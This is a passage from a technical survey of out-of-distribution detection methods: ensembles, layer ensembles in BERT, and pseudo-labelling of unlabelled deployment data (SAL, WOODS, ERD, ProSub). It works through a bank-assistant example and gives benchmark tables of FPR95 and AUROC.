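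Fang and colleagues average the networks' logits or inner features and then compute a single score, whereas Xia and Bouganis compute an energy score for each network and average those. Averaging logits lowers the score of inputs on which the networks disagree, while averaging energy scores does not reflect that disagreement. For example, if one network outputs logits of (5, 0) and another outputs (0, 5), each has an energy score of 5.01, so the average score is also 5.01. Averaging the logits first gives (2.5, 2.5) and a score of only 3.19. If both networks output (5, 0), either order gives 5.01. The two studies used different data and networks, so they do not show which order detects more out-of-distribution inputs.

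Most of the benefit came from the first extra network. Averaged over four OOD sets, FPR95 with the energy score was 56.2% for one DenseNet-121, 52.7% for two, 51.3% for three and 50.7% for four. With maximum softmax probability, the corresponding figures were 67.0%, 64.6%, 64.0% and 63.9%. Two vision transformers with the energy score had an FPR95 of 60.3%, compared with 67.3% for one. The reported variation between ensembles also shrank as they grew, partly because the researchers drew each ensemble of four from the same five networks, so any two of these ensembles shared at least three members.

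They also compared ensembles with single networks that have about the same number of parameters. The table shows FPR95 on ImageNet, averaged over the four OOD sets. It includes a single DenseNet-121 to separate the effect of ensembling from that of the architecture. GradNorm scores an input by the size of the gradients it produces.

| Score | One DenseNet-121 (8.0 million parameters) | Three DenseNet-121s (23.9 million) | One ResNet-50 (25.6 million) |
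|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| Energy | 56.2% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.4% | 72.6% | 83.2% |
| GradNorm | 71.7% | 67.7% | 63.4% |
| RankFeat | 55.4% | 41.2% | 79.9% |

The ensemble beats the ResNet-50 with every score except GradNorm. With RankFeat, it leads by 38.7 points, but 24.5 of those come from the architecture, because a single DenseNet-121 beats the ResNet-50 by that much with less than a third of its parameters. With the energy score, the ensemble leads by 6.6 points, of which the architecture accounts for 1.7 and ensembling for the rest.

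On CIFAR-10, a single larger network did better than an ensemble of smaller ones. With the energy score, three ResNet-18s with 33.5 million parameters in total had an average FPR95 of 41.2%, while one Wide ResNet with 36.5 million had 30.9%. The Wide ResNet also had the lower average with the other four scores tested. With the energy score, the gap came entirely from house numbers and one set of scenes. On the other three sets, the ensemble was about level or slightly ahead. Combining a Wide ResNet with a ResNet-18 gave an FPR95 of 27.5% on house numbers, worse than the Wide ResNet's 21.9% alone, so adding a weak member can hurt detection.

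The findings of Abe and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both groups find that ensembles beat their own members. Abe and colleagues also showed that a single network can equal an ensemble when models are matched by performance. In the ImageNet table, where models are matched by parameters, one particular network does not equal the ensemble, but another might. The CIFAR-10 results fit the claim of Abe and colleagues well.

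These results would conflict if ID performance determined OOD detection as it nearly determines accuracy under background shift. But it does not, since the five DenseNets vary widely in FPR95 despite having almost equal accuracy. Fang and colleagues' theorem does not help here because it concerns the accuracy of linear classifiers on shifted data rather than detection.

A builder with a fixed budget should therefore try a larger network and a better score before assuming an ensemble is worthwhile. An ensemble has the clearest advantage when results vary a lot between seeds and the builder has no OOD data for picking the best network. Models with equal parameter counts can also need different amounts of computation to run, because image networks reuse the same weights at many positions, and some reuse them far more than others. A comparison at equal computation would have to count the operations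 per image as well.

### Leaving out some of the ID classes

Members can also differ by design. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues, 2018) divides the ID classes into $K$ groups and trains $K$ classifiers, each of which treats a different group as outliers and learns to classify the rest. If the bank has 40 request types, it could form five groups of eight. One classifier would then learn to give low confidence to lost-card messages, and the other four would learn to classify them. All five should give low confidence to a restaurant booking, so its average confidence should be lower than that of a lost-card message.

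The loss resembles that of outlier exposure, but it compares average entropies instead of aiming for a uniform prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\max\big(0,\; m + \bar H_{\text{in}} - \bar H_{\text{out}}\big).$$

$\bar H_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{out}}$ are the average entropies on the kept and left-out classes, and the margin $m$ is 0.4. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.5, the gap between them is 0.3 and the penalty is $0.1\beta$. Once the gap reaches 0.4, the penalty is zero and training stops pushing the groups apart. With CIFAR-100 as ID and iSUN, a set of scenes, as OOD, this margin gave an AUROC of 95.7%. Increasing the gap without limit gave 88.3%, and labelling the left-out classes as an extra class gave 69.0%.

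At test time, the method first changes every pixel slightly to lower the softmax entropy, because the entropy falls more for ID images than for OOD images. It then adds each classifier's maximum softmax probability to its negative entropy, both computed with all logits divided by 1,000, and averages the sum over the classifiers. Changing the pixels reduced FPR95 on iSUN from 53.5% to 23.0%, but it requires an extra gradient computation for each classifier and has no direct equivalent for text.

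Vyas and colleagues compared five leave-out classifiers with ODIN, an earlier method that applies similar scaling and pixel changes to a single ordinary network. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset.

| OOD set | ODIN, DenseNet | Leave-out ensemble, DenseNet | ODIN, Wide ResNet | Leave-out ensemble, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 44.3% | 20.5% | 55.9% | 24.5% |
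| LSUN scenes, resized | 44.0% | 16.2% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| Uniform noise | 0.5% | 79.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.2% | 38.5% | 1.0% | 98.3% |

The ensemble did much better than ODIN on photographs but failed on noise, which ODIN detects most easily. The left-out classes contain only photographs of objects, so the classifiers learn little from them about other kinds of images. The results on noise also depended heavily on how the classes were divided into groups. For the Wide ResNet, FPR95 on uniform noise averaged 47.7% over five random divisions, with a standard deviation of 47.2 points.

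The method trains only on ID data, but it uses real OOD data for tuning. Vyas and colleagues chose its settings on iSUN, and after every pass through the training data they checked the detector on OOD validation images to decide which version of each classifier to keep. Because iSUN and LSUN both consist of scenes, tuning on iSUN probably helps on LSUN. A bank that follows the published procedure therefore needs a small set of real OOD messages, in addition to the ID labels listed for this variant in the first section. Grouping classes at random worked better than dividing them by hand to spread similar classes across the groups (23.0% against 40.2% on iSUN), so the bank doesn't need to sort its request types by meaning. Using more groups did not reliably help. Three groups gave 32.4%, five gave 23.0%, ten gave 28.7% and twenty gave 23.9%.

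### Combining the layers of one text model

An option that uses less compute is to treat the layers of one network as the ensemble members. The base version of BERT, a pretrained language model that many text classifiers build on, has twelve layers, and each produces a different representation of a sentence. A simple layer ensemble computes an OOD score from every layer and adds the scores. Cho, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, found that this helps mainly with far-OOD inputs. On near-OOD inputs, the sum often did worse than the best single layer, although a builder without OOD data cannot know which layer is best.

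LaCL trains the layers jointly. A small added network compresses each layer's representation from 768 numbers to 64, and the twelve results are joined into a single vector of 768. A supervised contrastive loss pulls the vectors of messages with the same label together and pushes others apart. A second loss penalises strong correlation between neighbouring layers' compressed features, so that each layer contributes different information. The OOD score is the cosine similarity between a message's vector and the closest vector from the training set.

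The experiments use three collections of requests to assistants: CLINC150, Snips, and Banking77, which contains banking requests. The table gives FPR95 for BERT, with cosine similarity as the score throughout. In the first two rows, half of a collection's request types are ID and the other half are OOD.

| ID and OOD data | Last layer only | Sum over layers | LaCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, split in half | 55.6% | 52.5% | 35.7% |
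| CLINC150, split in half | 39.0% | 37.2% | 26.6% |
| CLINC150 against Banking77 | 13.1% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| CLINC150 against Snips | 27.1% | 11.5% | 8.1% |

LaCL does best in every row, and unlike the leave-out classifiers it trains without OOD data. In a separate test by Cho and colleagues on the divided banking requests, more than three quarters of its gain came from contrastive training rather than from combining layers. Contrastive training alone lowered FPR95 from 55.4% to 39.6%. Compressing and joining the layers lowered it to 37.6%, and the penalty on correlated features lowered it to 35.1%.

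Many of the remaining errors involve misleading keywords. The model classified "What oil is best for chicken" as a question about changing a car's oil, and a search for cheap rental skis as a search for a car rental. It also handled typing errors and slang poorly. All twelve layers process the same words in the same network, so they may well make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot correct.

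### Running only part of the ensemble

Most inputs may not need every member. *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (2021) attaches a classifier to each layer of a language model and trains these classifiers to be both accurate and different from each other. As an input passes through the layers, a voting rule combines the predictions so far and decides whether to stop. This speeds up ordinary classification. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) apply early stopping to OOD detection for requests to assistants in *Two Birds One Stone*. They argue that later layers can "overthink" an input, so stopping sooner may improve the decision as well as save time. Their dynamic ensemble, trained with an ensemble-based method, was faster and performed better than earlier methods on three collections of requests.

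A deep ensemble can save computation in a similar way. The bank could run one network on every message and run the other four only if the first score falls close to the threshold. If a fifth of the messages do, the bank runs an average of $1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.8$ networks per message instead of five. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) examines when such arrangements make ensembles more efficient than single models. The bank still has to train all five networks, and a message that the first network scores far on the wrong side of the threshold never reaches the others.

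## Pseudo-labelling unlabelled data from deployment

Once the bank's assistant is running, customers send it the messages that its detector has to judge, including OOD ones such as requests to book a restaurant. These messages are unlabelled, but an algorithm can guess which are OOD and train a detector on its guesses, called pseudo-labels. The OOD examples then come from real customers, whereas the sentences a builder collects for outlier exposure may look nothing like what customers write.

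Most work on wild data uses the mixture from the first section, in which each message comes from the OOD distribution $P_{\text{out}}$ with probability $\pi$ and otherwise from the distribution of the labelled training data. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) calls the setting stationary if later OOD inputs also follow $P_{\text{out}}$, and non-stationary if they come from another distribution.

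Using the mixture assumes that OOD inputs reach the log before the builder trains the detector. If the bank trains on June's messages and customers start asking for concert tickets in July, the detector has never seen such a request. The assistant also needs another detector while the log fills up.

### Filtering wild inputs by their gradients

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAL (Separate And Learn), which picks out likely outliers from unlabelled deployment data and then trains a detector on them.

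1. The builder trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled ID data and computes the average gradient of its loss over those data. A gradient has one entry per weight and gives the change in the loss for a small change in that weight.
2. The classifier predicts a label for each wild input. The builder computes the gradient of the loss for that label and subtracts the average from step 1, which leaves a vector $g_i$.
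3. The builder finds the direction $v$ along which these vectors vary most, $v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\sum_i \langle u, g_i\rangle^2$.
4. Each wild input gets a filter score $\tau_i = \langle g_i, v\rangle^2$.
5. Inputs with $\tau_i > T$ become candidate outliers. The builder can choose $T$ so that, for example, 95% of the labelled ID inputs score below it.
6. The builder adds an output to the classifier and trains it to separate the labelled ID data from the candidates, while the classifier keeps learning its classes. Wild inputs below the threshold play no further part.

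The last layer of a classifier shows why gradients can help identify OOD inputs. The length of the gradient in that layer is the length of the input's feature vector times the distance between the predicted probabilities and the predicted label. This distance is 0.02 for a confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 0.73 for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Inputs with uncertain predictions therefore tend to have long gradients, but an OOD input that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class has a short gradient and may pass the filter.

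With CIFAR-100 as ID and an OOD share of 10% in the wild data, SAL's FPR95 averaged 1.9% over five OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the average was 0.7%. For the near-OOD pair with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, SAL's FPR95 was 24.5%. In all these experiments, the OOD test images came from the same dataset as the OOD part of the wild data.

Both stages contribute to the result. When Du and colleagues filtered with GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient without projecting it, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9% to 23.8%. GradNorm also takes its gradients from a different loss, so the projection may not explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-10, skipping step 6 and using the filter score as the detector raised FPR95 from 0.7% to 16.9%.

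### The error bounds and their conditions

SAL's theory bounds the two errors of the filter. $\text{ERR}_{\text{in}}$ is the share of ID inputs in the wild data that it flags, and $\text{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ is the share of OOD inputs that it misses. Let $n$ be the number of labelled inputs, $m$ the number of wild inputs, $d$ the number of weights and $R^*_{\text{in}}$ the lowest expected ID loss the classifier can reach. The constant $\beta_1$ limits how fast gradients change with the weights, and $M'$ is the largest possible filter score. Two further terms stand for sampling error, $e_n = \sqrt{d/n}$ for the labelled data and $e_m = \sqrt{d/((1-\pi)m)}$ for the wild data. With probability at least 0.9,

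$$\text{ERR}_{\text{in}} \le \frac{8\beta_1 R^*_{\text{in}} + O(e_n + e_m)}{T},$$

$$\text{ERR}_{\text{out}} \le \delta(T) + \frac{1}{\pi}\,O\!\left(e_n + \max\Big\{e_m,\ \frac{\Delta}{\pi\sqrt{(1-\pi)m}}\Big\}\right), \qquad \delta(T) = \frac{\max\{0,\,1-\Delta/\pi\}}{1-T/M'}.$$

The filter flags few ID inputs if the ID classes are easy to learn and data are plentiful. It misses few OOD inputs if they also change the average gradient enough. $\Delta$ measures that change, growing with $\zeta$, a lower bound on the distance between the average gradients of ID and wild data, and falling with $R^*_{\text{in}}$. If $\Delta = 0.08$, $\pi = 0.1$ and $T$ is a tenth of $M'$, then $\delta(T) = 0.2/0.9$, so with unlimited data the filter misses at most 22% of OOD inputs. If $\Delta \ge \pi$, then $\delta(T)$ is zero.

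The theorem requires a smooth loss, enough data of both kinds, and a gap of more than $\zeta$ for every classifier with a low ID loss. A sufficient condition for $\delta(T)=0$ is

$$\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta_1 R^*_{\text{in}}} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}.$$

Du and colleagues treat the first term as negligible because large networks can reach an ID loss near zero. With CIFAR-100 as ID and photographs of textures as OOD, they measured $\zeta = 2.49$ at $\pi = 0.5$, above the 0.71 required by the condition. The condition also held at the other values of $\pi$ they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

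The condition gets harder to meet as OOD inputs become rarer, because $\zeta$ shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\pi}$. Only the OOD part of the wild data moves the average gradient, so $\zeta$ is at most $\pi D$, where $D$ is the distance between the average gradients of ID and OOD data. Without the first term, the condition therefore requires $D \ge 1.011/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 3.2 at an OOD share of 10% and 10.1 at 1%.

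A further bound covers the detector from step 6. If its loss never exceeds $L$, its expected loss on ID and OOD inputs exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

$$\frac{3.5L\,\delta(T)}{1-\delta(T)} + \frac{9L\beta_1}{(1-\delta(T))\,T}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,R^*_{\text{in}},$$

plus terms that vanish as the data grow. The factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is 9 at an OOD share of 10% and 99 at 1%, so the same remaining ID loss matters eleven times as much.

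These bounds show what the filter depends on, but they are too loose to guarantee anything about a real network's error rate. For a network with a million weights and the 25,000 labelled images used in the experiments, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is already about 6.3, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

### How pure the pseudo-labels are

For the builder, the practical question is what share of the candidates is really OOD. This purity is the filter's precision, and like the precision in the first section, it falls as OOD inputs become rarer:

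$$\text{purity} = \frac{\pi(1-\text{ERR}_{\text{out}})}{\pi(1-\text{ERR}_{\text{out}}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{ERR}_{\text{in}}}.$$

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 messages through a filter that flags 80% of OOD messages and 5% of ID messages. If 100 messages are OOD, the filter flags 80 of them along with 45 legitimate requests, so purity is 64%. If only 10 are OOD, it flags 8 of them and about 50 legitimate requests, and purity falls to about 14%.

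Du and colleagues measured the errors of SAL's filter with CIFAR-100 as ID and textures as OOD. The purity column follows from their figures.

| OOD share of wild data | OOD inputs missed | ID inputs flagged | Purity | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.6% |
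| 90% | 26% | 4.8% | 99% | 5.9% |

Purity rises from 52% to 99%, yet the final FPR95 hardly changes. This could happen if the filter always makes its mistakes on the same unusual 5% of banking requests, such as those in heavy slang. SAL gives the labelled ID data and the candidates equal total weight in training. At a purity of 64%, slang requests make up 5% of the ID side and 36% of the outlier side, so an ideal detector gives them a probability of $0.05/(0.05+0.36) = 12\%$ of being ID. At a purity of 14%, that probability is 5%. The detector learns to reject slang in both cases, but FPR95 is measured at a threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs anyway, so it may not reflect the harm to customers who write in slang.

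SAL leaves the OOD inputs it misses out of training, so they don't add false labels. But they are probably the ones that are hardest for the classifier to distinguish from ID inputs, so the detector learns only from the easier ones.

Repeating the procedure can make both errors worse. If the bank uses its new detector to filter next month's log, slang requests will stand out more than before and enter the outlier set again, while the OOD messages that the detector has learned to accept will stay out of it. Because the log is unlabelled, nothing in it corrects these mistakes.

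### Constraining the error rate instead of labelling inputs

WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, does not decide which wild inputs are OOD. It trains the detector to accept as few wild inputs as possible, subject to two limits. The detector may reject at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled ID inputs, and the classification loss may not exceed $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta\; P_{\text{wild}}(\text{accept}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{in}}(\text{reject}) \le \alpha, \quad \text{classification loss} \le \tau.$$

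This works because the acceptance rate on wild data is $(1-\pi)$ times the rate on ID inputs plus $\pi$ times the rate on OOD inputs. If two detectors both accept 95% of ID inputs, but one accepts 10% of OOD inputs and the other 60%, then at $\pi = 0.1$ they accept 86.5% and 91.5% of the wild data. The lower acceptance rate therefore identifies the better detector without OOD labels. Without the limit on rejected ID inputs, the best solution would be to reject everything.

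The signal weakens as OOD inputs become rarer. At $\pi = 0.01$, the two detectors accept 94.15% and 94.65% of the wild data, a difference of 5 messages in 1,000. But the number of legitimate requests each detector rejects varies by about 7 between samples of 1,000 messages. The WOODS bound on excess OOD error also grows as $\pi$ shrinks, because it contains the sampling error divided by $\pi$.

Counting accepted inputs gives no useful gradients, so WOODS replaces each count with a smooth function of the energy score. It enforces the limits by adding penalties to the training loss. If the ID loss exceeds its limit by $u$, the penalty is $\lambda u + \frac{\beta}{2}u^2$. After each pass through the data, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ by an amount proportional to $u$, and it multiplies $\beta$ by 1.1 or 1.5 if $u$ is still too large. For example, with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda = 0$ and $u = 0.1$,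 the penalty is 0.005. If $\lambda$ then rises to 0.1 while $\beta$ and $u$ stay the same, the penalty triples to 0.015.

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-100 when 10% of the wild data are OOD and the OOD images in training and testing come from the same source. The average also covers two further sets of scenes. Outlier exposure and the energy loss treat all the wild data as outliers, including the 90% that are ID. One version of WOODS uses the energy score, and the other adds a small network for detection.

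| Method | FPR95, house numbers | FPR95, textures | FPR95, Places365 | FPR95, average | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 85.8% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 1.6% | 27.9% | 60.2% | 18.9% | 71.7% |
| Energy loss | 1.5% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 19.7% | 73.5% |
| WOODS, energy score | 0.5% | 17.9% | 37.9% | 11.5% | 74.8% |
| WOODS, added network | 0.1% | 9.1% | 29.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% |
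| SAL | 0.1% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 73.7% |

Outlier exposure removes most of the error even on heavily contaminated data, so access to the right OOD source matters more here than the method. SAL leads the better version of WOODS by 5.9 points on average, and Places365 accounts for 5.2 of those points. SAL's ID accuracy is slightly lower.

The extra complexity of WOODS is worthwhile when OOD inputs are scarce. Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied the OOD share, using a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images as the OOD data in both training and testing. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

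| OOD share of wild data | Outlier exposure | Energy loss | WOODS, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 72.2% | 64.2% | 55.5% |
| 20% | 65.4% | 56.1% | 49.9% |
| 50% | 53.7% | 48.1% | 45.0% |
| 100% | 44.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |

When outliers make up 5% of the unlabelled data, WOODS beats outlier exposure by 13 points. It has no advantage when the data is all outliers, and its own error is 17 points higher at 5% than at 100%. SAL's FPR95 stayed flat on textures, but this OOD source is harder, so the earlier table does not establish that contamination is harmless in general.

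### Giving every wild input the same arbitrary label

Separately trained networks often agree on OOD inputs, as discussed in the previous section. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) uses wild data to make them disagree. Its method, ERD, starts with several copies of a trained classifier and assigns each copy a different ID class. Each copy then trains on the correctly labelled ID data and the wild data, with every wild input labelled as that copy's class. Training stops when accuracy on held-out ID data is highest.

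At the bank, one copy would train on the log with every message labelled "lost card", and another with every message labelled "balance". On transfer requests, these labels conflict with many correctly labelled examples in the training set, so both copies keep predicting "transfer" for some time. Few or no labelled examples contradict the labels on a restaurant booking, so the copies learn those labels quickly and disagree about the booking. With too much training, they would also fit the wrong labels on the transfer requests and disagree about everything in the log.

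The score is the average disagreement over all pairs of the $K$ copies, with a minus sign so that higher means more ID:

$$s(x) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|p_k^{(i)}(x) - p_k^{(j)}(x)\big|.$$

If two copies predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for the booking, the score is −0.85. If both predict (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) for the transfer request, the score is 0.

Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network if the data fall into separable clusters of similar size. At that time, the network fits all the labelled data and the arbitrary labels on OOD inputs, but not the wrong labels on ID inputs. The proof would not cover rare OOD inputs, because it requires clusters of similar size, but Țifrea and colleagues report good detection across a broad range of OOD proportions.

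Their main experiments split the classes of one dataset in half, so all OOD inputs are near-OOD. Half of the wild data are OOD, a far larger share than in the main comparison of WOODS and SAL. The table gives AUROC. The simple classifier learns to separate the labelled data from the wild data and also uses early stopping.

| Dataset, split in half | Ordinary ensemble of five | Outlier exposure | Simple classifier | ERD, three networks |
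|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 92% | 85% | 81% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 82% | 85% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 74% | 66% | 81% |

ERD leads in every row even though its networks are smaller than those of most competitors. A method that is given the true OOD share of the wild data reached 96% on house numbers, but only 61% and 53% on the other two. On a set of medical imaging tasks with unseen diseases, ERD raised average AUROC from 85% for the best competitor to 91%. The comparison with outlier exposure is uneven because ERD trained on unlabelled images from the OOD classes in the test, while outlier exposure trained only on general photographs.

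### Testing on the source that supplied the wild data

The most impressive results above come from the stationary setting, where the wild data contain the same kind of OOD input as the test set and so include targeted OOD data without labels. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested WOODS in a non-stationary setting, with the subset of 80 Million Tiny Images as the OOD part of the wild data and the usual datasets as test sets. In both settings, CIFAR-100 was ID and 10% of the wild data was OOD. Training was half as long in the non-stationary runs, so the change of OOD source may not account for the whole difference in results.

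| OOD test set | Energy score, no wild data | WOODS, same source in the wild data | WOODS, different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 79.5% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 35.3% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places365 | 80.6% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average FPR95 | 72.1% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

WOODS still improves on the plain energy score by 18 points, but it loses more than two thirds of its gain. On house numbers it goes from near-perfect detection to accepting most of the OOD images. The procedure also used some OOD images for validation, so a bank that copies it would have to identify a few real OOD messages first.

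SAL's performance drops less in a similar test on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. Its average FPR95 over the same five sets rises from 0.7% to 7.5%, compared with 9.6% for WOODS. But WOODS has a slightly higher average AUROC, at 97.9% against 97.5%. SAL therefore no longer clearly outperforms WOODS when the OOD source changes, as it does in the stationary setting.

A more recent test on plant diseases had a similar result. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) trained WOODS on wild data made up of equal shares of leaf photographs and general images, then tested it on cars, textures and flowers. Outlier exposure and the energy loss were trained with the same general images, but labelled as OOD. On flowers, the near-OOD set, AUROC was 76% for WOODS, 83% for outlier exposure, 95% for the energy loss and 42% for an ordinary classifier. WOODS also scored lower than outlier exposure and the energy loss on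 cars and textures. Part of the gap is probably due to the lack of outlier labels in the wild data, although this is a small study by one researcher with little tuning of any method.

Training was also unstable. In the first attempts, one penalty weight grew beyond 20 and validation accuracy fell by 20%. The fix was to update $\lambda$ a hundred times more slowly, let the detector reject 10% of ID inputs instead of 5%, and cap the penalty weights at 5 (the original method has no cap).

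### Rare OOD inputs and drifting ID data

Rare OOD inputs not only lower purity but also may no longer determine SAL's direction $v$. Suppose the gradients of OOD messages deviate from the average by 2 along one axis, and those of ID messages by about 0.22 along another. Among 1,000 messages with 100 OOD, the squared deviations sum to $100 \times 4 = 400$ on the OOD axis and $900 \times 0.05 = 45$ on the ID axis, so $v$ points along the OOD axis. With 10 OOD messages, the sums are 40 and 49.5, so $v$ instead follows the ordinary variation among banking requests, and every OOD message gets a filter score of zero. None of the experiments with SAL or WOODS described here used an OOD share below 5%. Țifrea and colleagues also advise against using ERD for isolated outliers, such as a single strange X-ray, because the wild data should contain at least a few examples of each new class, as it would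 during an outbreak of a new disease.

Drift in the ID data violates the mixture model's assumption that every difference between the wild data and the training data comes from OOD inputs. Suppose the bank's 1,000 messages contain 100 OOD messages, 200 legitimate requests in a new slang and 700 ordinary ones. If the filter flags half of the slang requests and has its usual error rates on the rest, the candidates are 80 OOD messages, 100 slang requests and 35 ordinary ones. Purity falls from 64% to 37%, and legitimate slang requests become the largest group of candidates.

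WOODS has the same weakness. Its limit on false rejections covers only the labelled ID data, so it can reduce its training loss by rejecting the new slang without violating any constraint. ERD can also detect mild background shifts, such as slightly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Țifrea and colleagues count this as a success, but for this bank it would be a fault.

SCONE, a 2023 extension of WOODS, adds drifted ID inputs to the mixture as a third component. It uses an energy margin to keep the detector from rejecting inputs that look different but still belong to a known class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes SCONE but does not test it, because the training images already varied so much that any stronger distortion made the plants unrecognisable.

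### Updating the detector while it runs

Test-time methods are meant to shorten the delay between the arrival of a new kind of input and the detector's response. They use incoming inputs to improve detection. Lu and colleagues distinguish them from post-hoc methods, which also start from a finished model but compute a fixed score. In principle, a test-time method could start learning about concert tickets on the first day customers ask for them.

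A detector that updates continuously also has less evidence for each decision. SAL processes the whole log before it labels anything, while a continuously updated detector must label the first messages of a kind before any more arrive. Its mistakes then affect the labels of all later messages. Monthly retraining has the same feedback, but gives people more time to notice the mistakes. Țifrea and colleagues state that neither ERD nor earlier methods of its type suit real-time detection.

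A fixed threshold is a particular problem when the OOD share changes over time. Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2024), in *ProSub*, replace it with a probability that they re-estimate throughout training. Their setting is semi-supervised classification, where few inputs have labels and the unlabelled ones may include unknown classes. ProSub scores an input by the angle between its features and the space spanned by the class means. After every batch, it updates its estimates of how these scores are distributed for ID and for OOD inputs. Bayes' theorem then gives

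$$P(\text{OOD} \mid s) = \frac{\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(s)}{\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(s) + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(s)},$$

and the algorithm draws each pseudo-label at random with this probability.

If a score is 16 times as common among OOD messages as among ID messages, ProSub labels a message with that score OOD 64% of the time at $\pi = 0.1$, but only 14% of the time at $\pi = 0.01$. These percentages match the purity example, where the filter flagged 80% of OOD and 5% of ID messages. A fixed threshold would label all such messages OOD at either value of $\pi$. When OOD messages are rare, ProSub mostly trains on these messages as ID, which protects unusual customers but mislabels most of the real OOD messages among them. The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the two estimated distributions and the value of $\pi$.

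Human review can correct errors that no calculation on unlabelled data can detect. Țifrea and colleagues imagine a hospital that runs its detector at the end of each week. Experts examine the flagged X-rays during the following week and add them, with correct labels, to the training set for both the diagnostic system and the detector. If 1% of the bank's messages were OOD, an employee would read about 58 flagged messages out of every 1,000, find 8 real OOD messages, and return 50 legitimate requests, including those with slang, to the ID data. To find OOD messages that the filter missed, the employee would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged messages.

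## Pseudo-labels without any deployment data

A bank that has not yet launched its assistant has no live messages to sort into ID and OOD, but it could use its existing data to make two other kinds of pseudo-label. If its old messages aren't labeled by request type, an algorithm can group them and treat each group as a class. If they are labeled and the bank has made pseudo-outliers from them, an algorithm can give each pseudo-outlier a soft label, which splits the probability between "OOD" and the known request types.

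### Inventing classes for unlabelled ID data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021) clusters the in-distribution images, then fine-tunes a network using the clusters as class labels.

The clustering algorithm, SCAN, first trains a network to give altered copies of the same image similar features. It then uses these features to find each image's nearest neighbours, and trains a classifier $C$ with $K$ outputs to put neighbours in the same cluster. The loss for an image $x$ and a neighbour $\tilde x$ is $-\log\big(C(x)\cdot C(\tilde x)\big)$. With three clusters, the loss is 0.20 if both predictions are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), 1.10 if both are uniform, and 2.38 if they are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Putting every image in one cluster would also make this loss small, so another term pushes the clusters towards equal size. Finally,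 the classifier trains on its own cluster assignments.

The fine-tuning uses a different network, already pretrained on a large image collection, which learns to predict each ID image's cluster. The detector then compares the features $z(x)$ of a new image with those of the training images:

$$s(x) = -\min_i \operatorname{dist}\big(z(x), z(x_i)\big).$$

Keeping the two networks separate improves detection. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the two-stage method had an AUROC of 93.3%, compared with 89.3% for running SCAN directly on a pretrained ResNet-152. Cohen and colleagues believe the clustering loss makes the network forget what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on finished clusters also causes some forgetting, and a builder without OOD images cannot tell which epoch is best. They therefore average the network's weights over five epochs. The averaged network had a higher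 AUROC than any single epoch, which ranged from 88.9% to 92.9%.

The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID. The rows without fine-tuning apply the same nearest-neighbour idea to the pretrained features.

| Network | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | LSUN scenes, carefully resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no fine-tuning | 83.3% | 95.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18, fine-tuned on clusters | 90.8% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
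| ResNet-152, no fine-tuning | 86.5% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on clusters | 93.3% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
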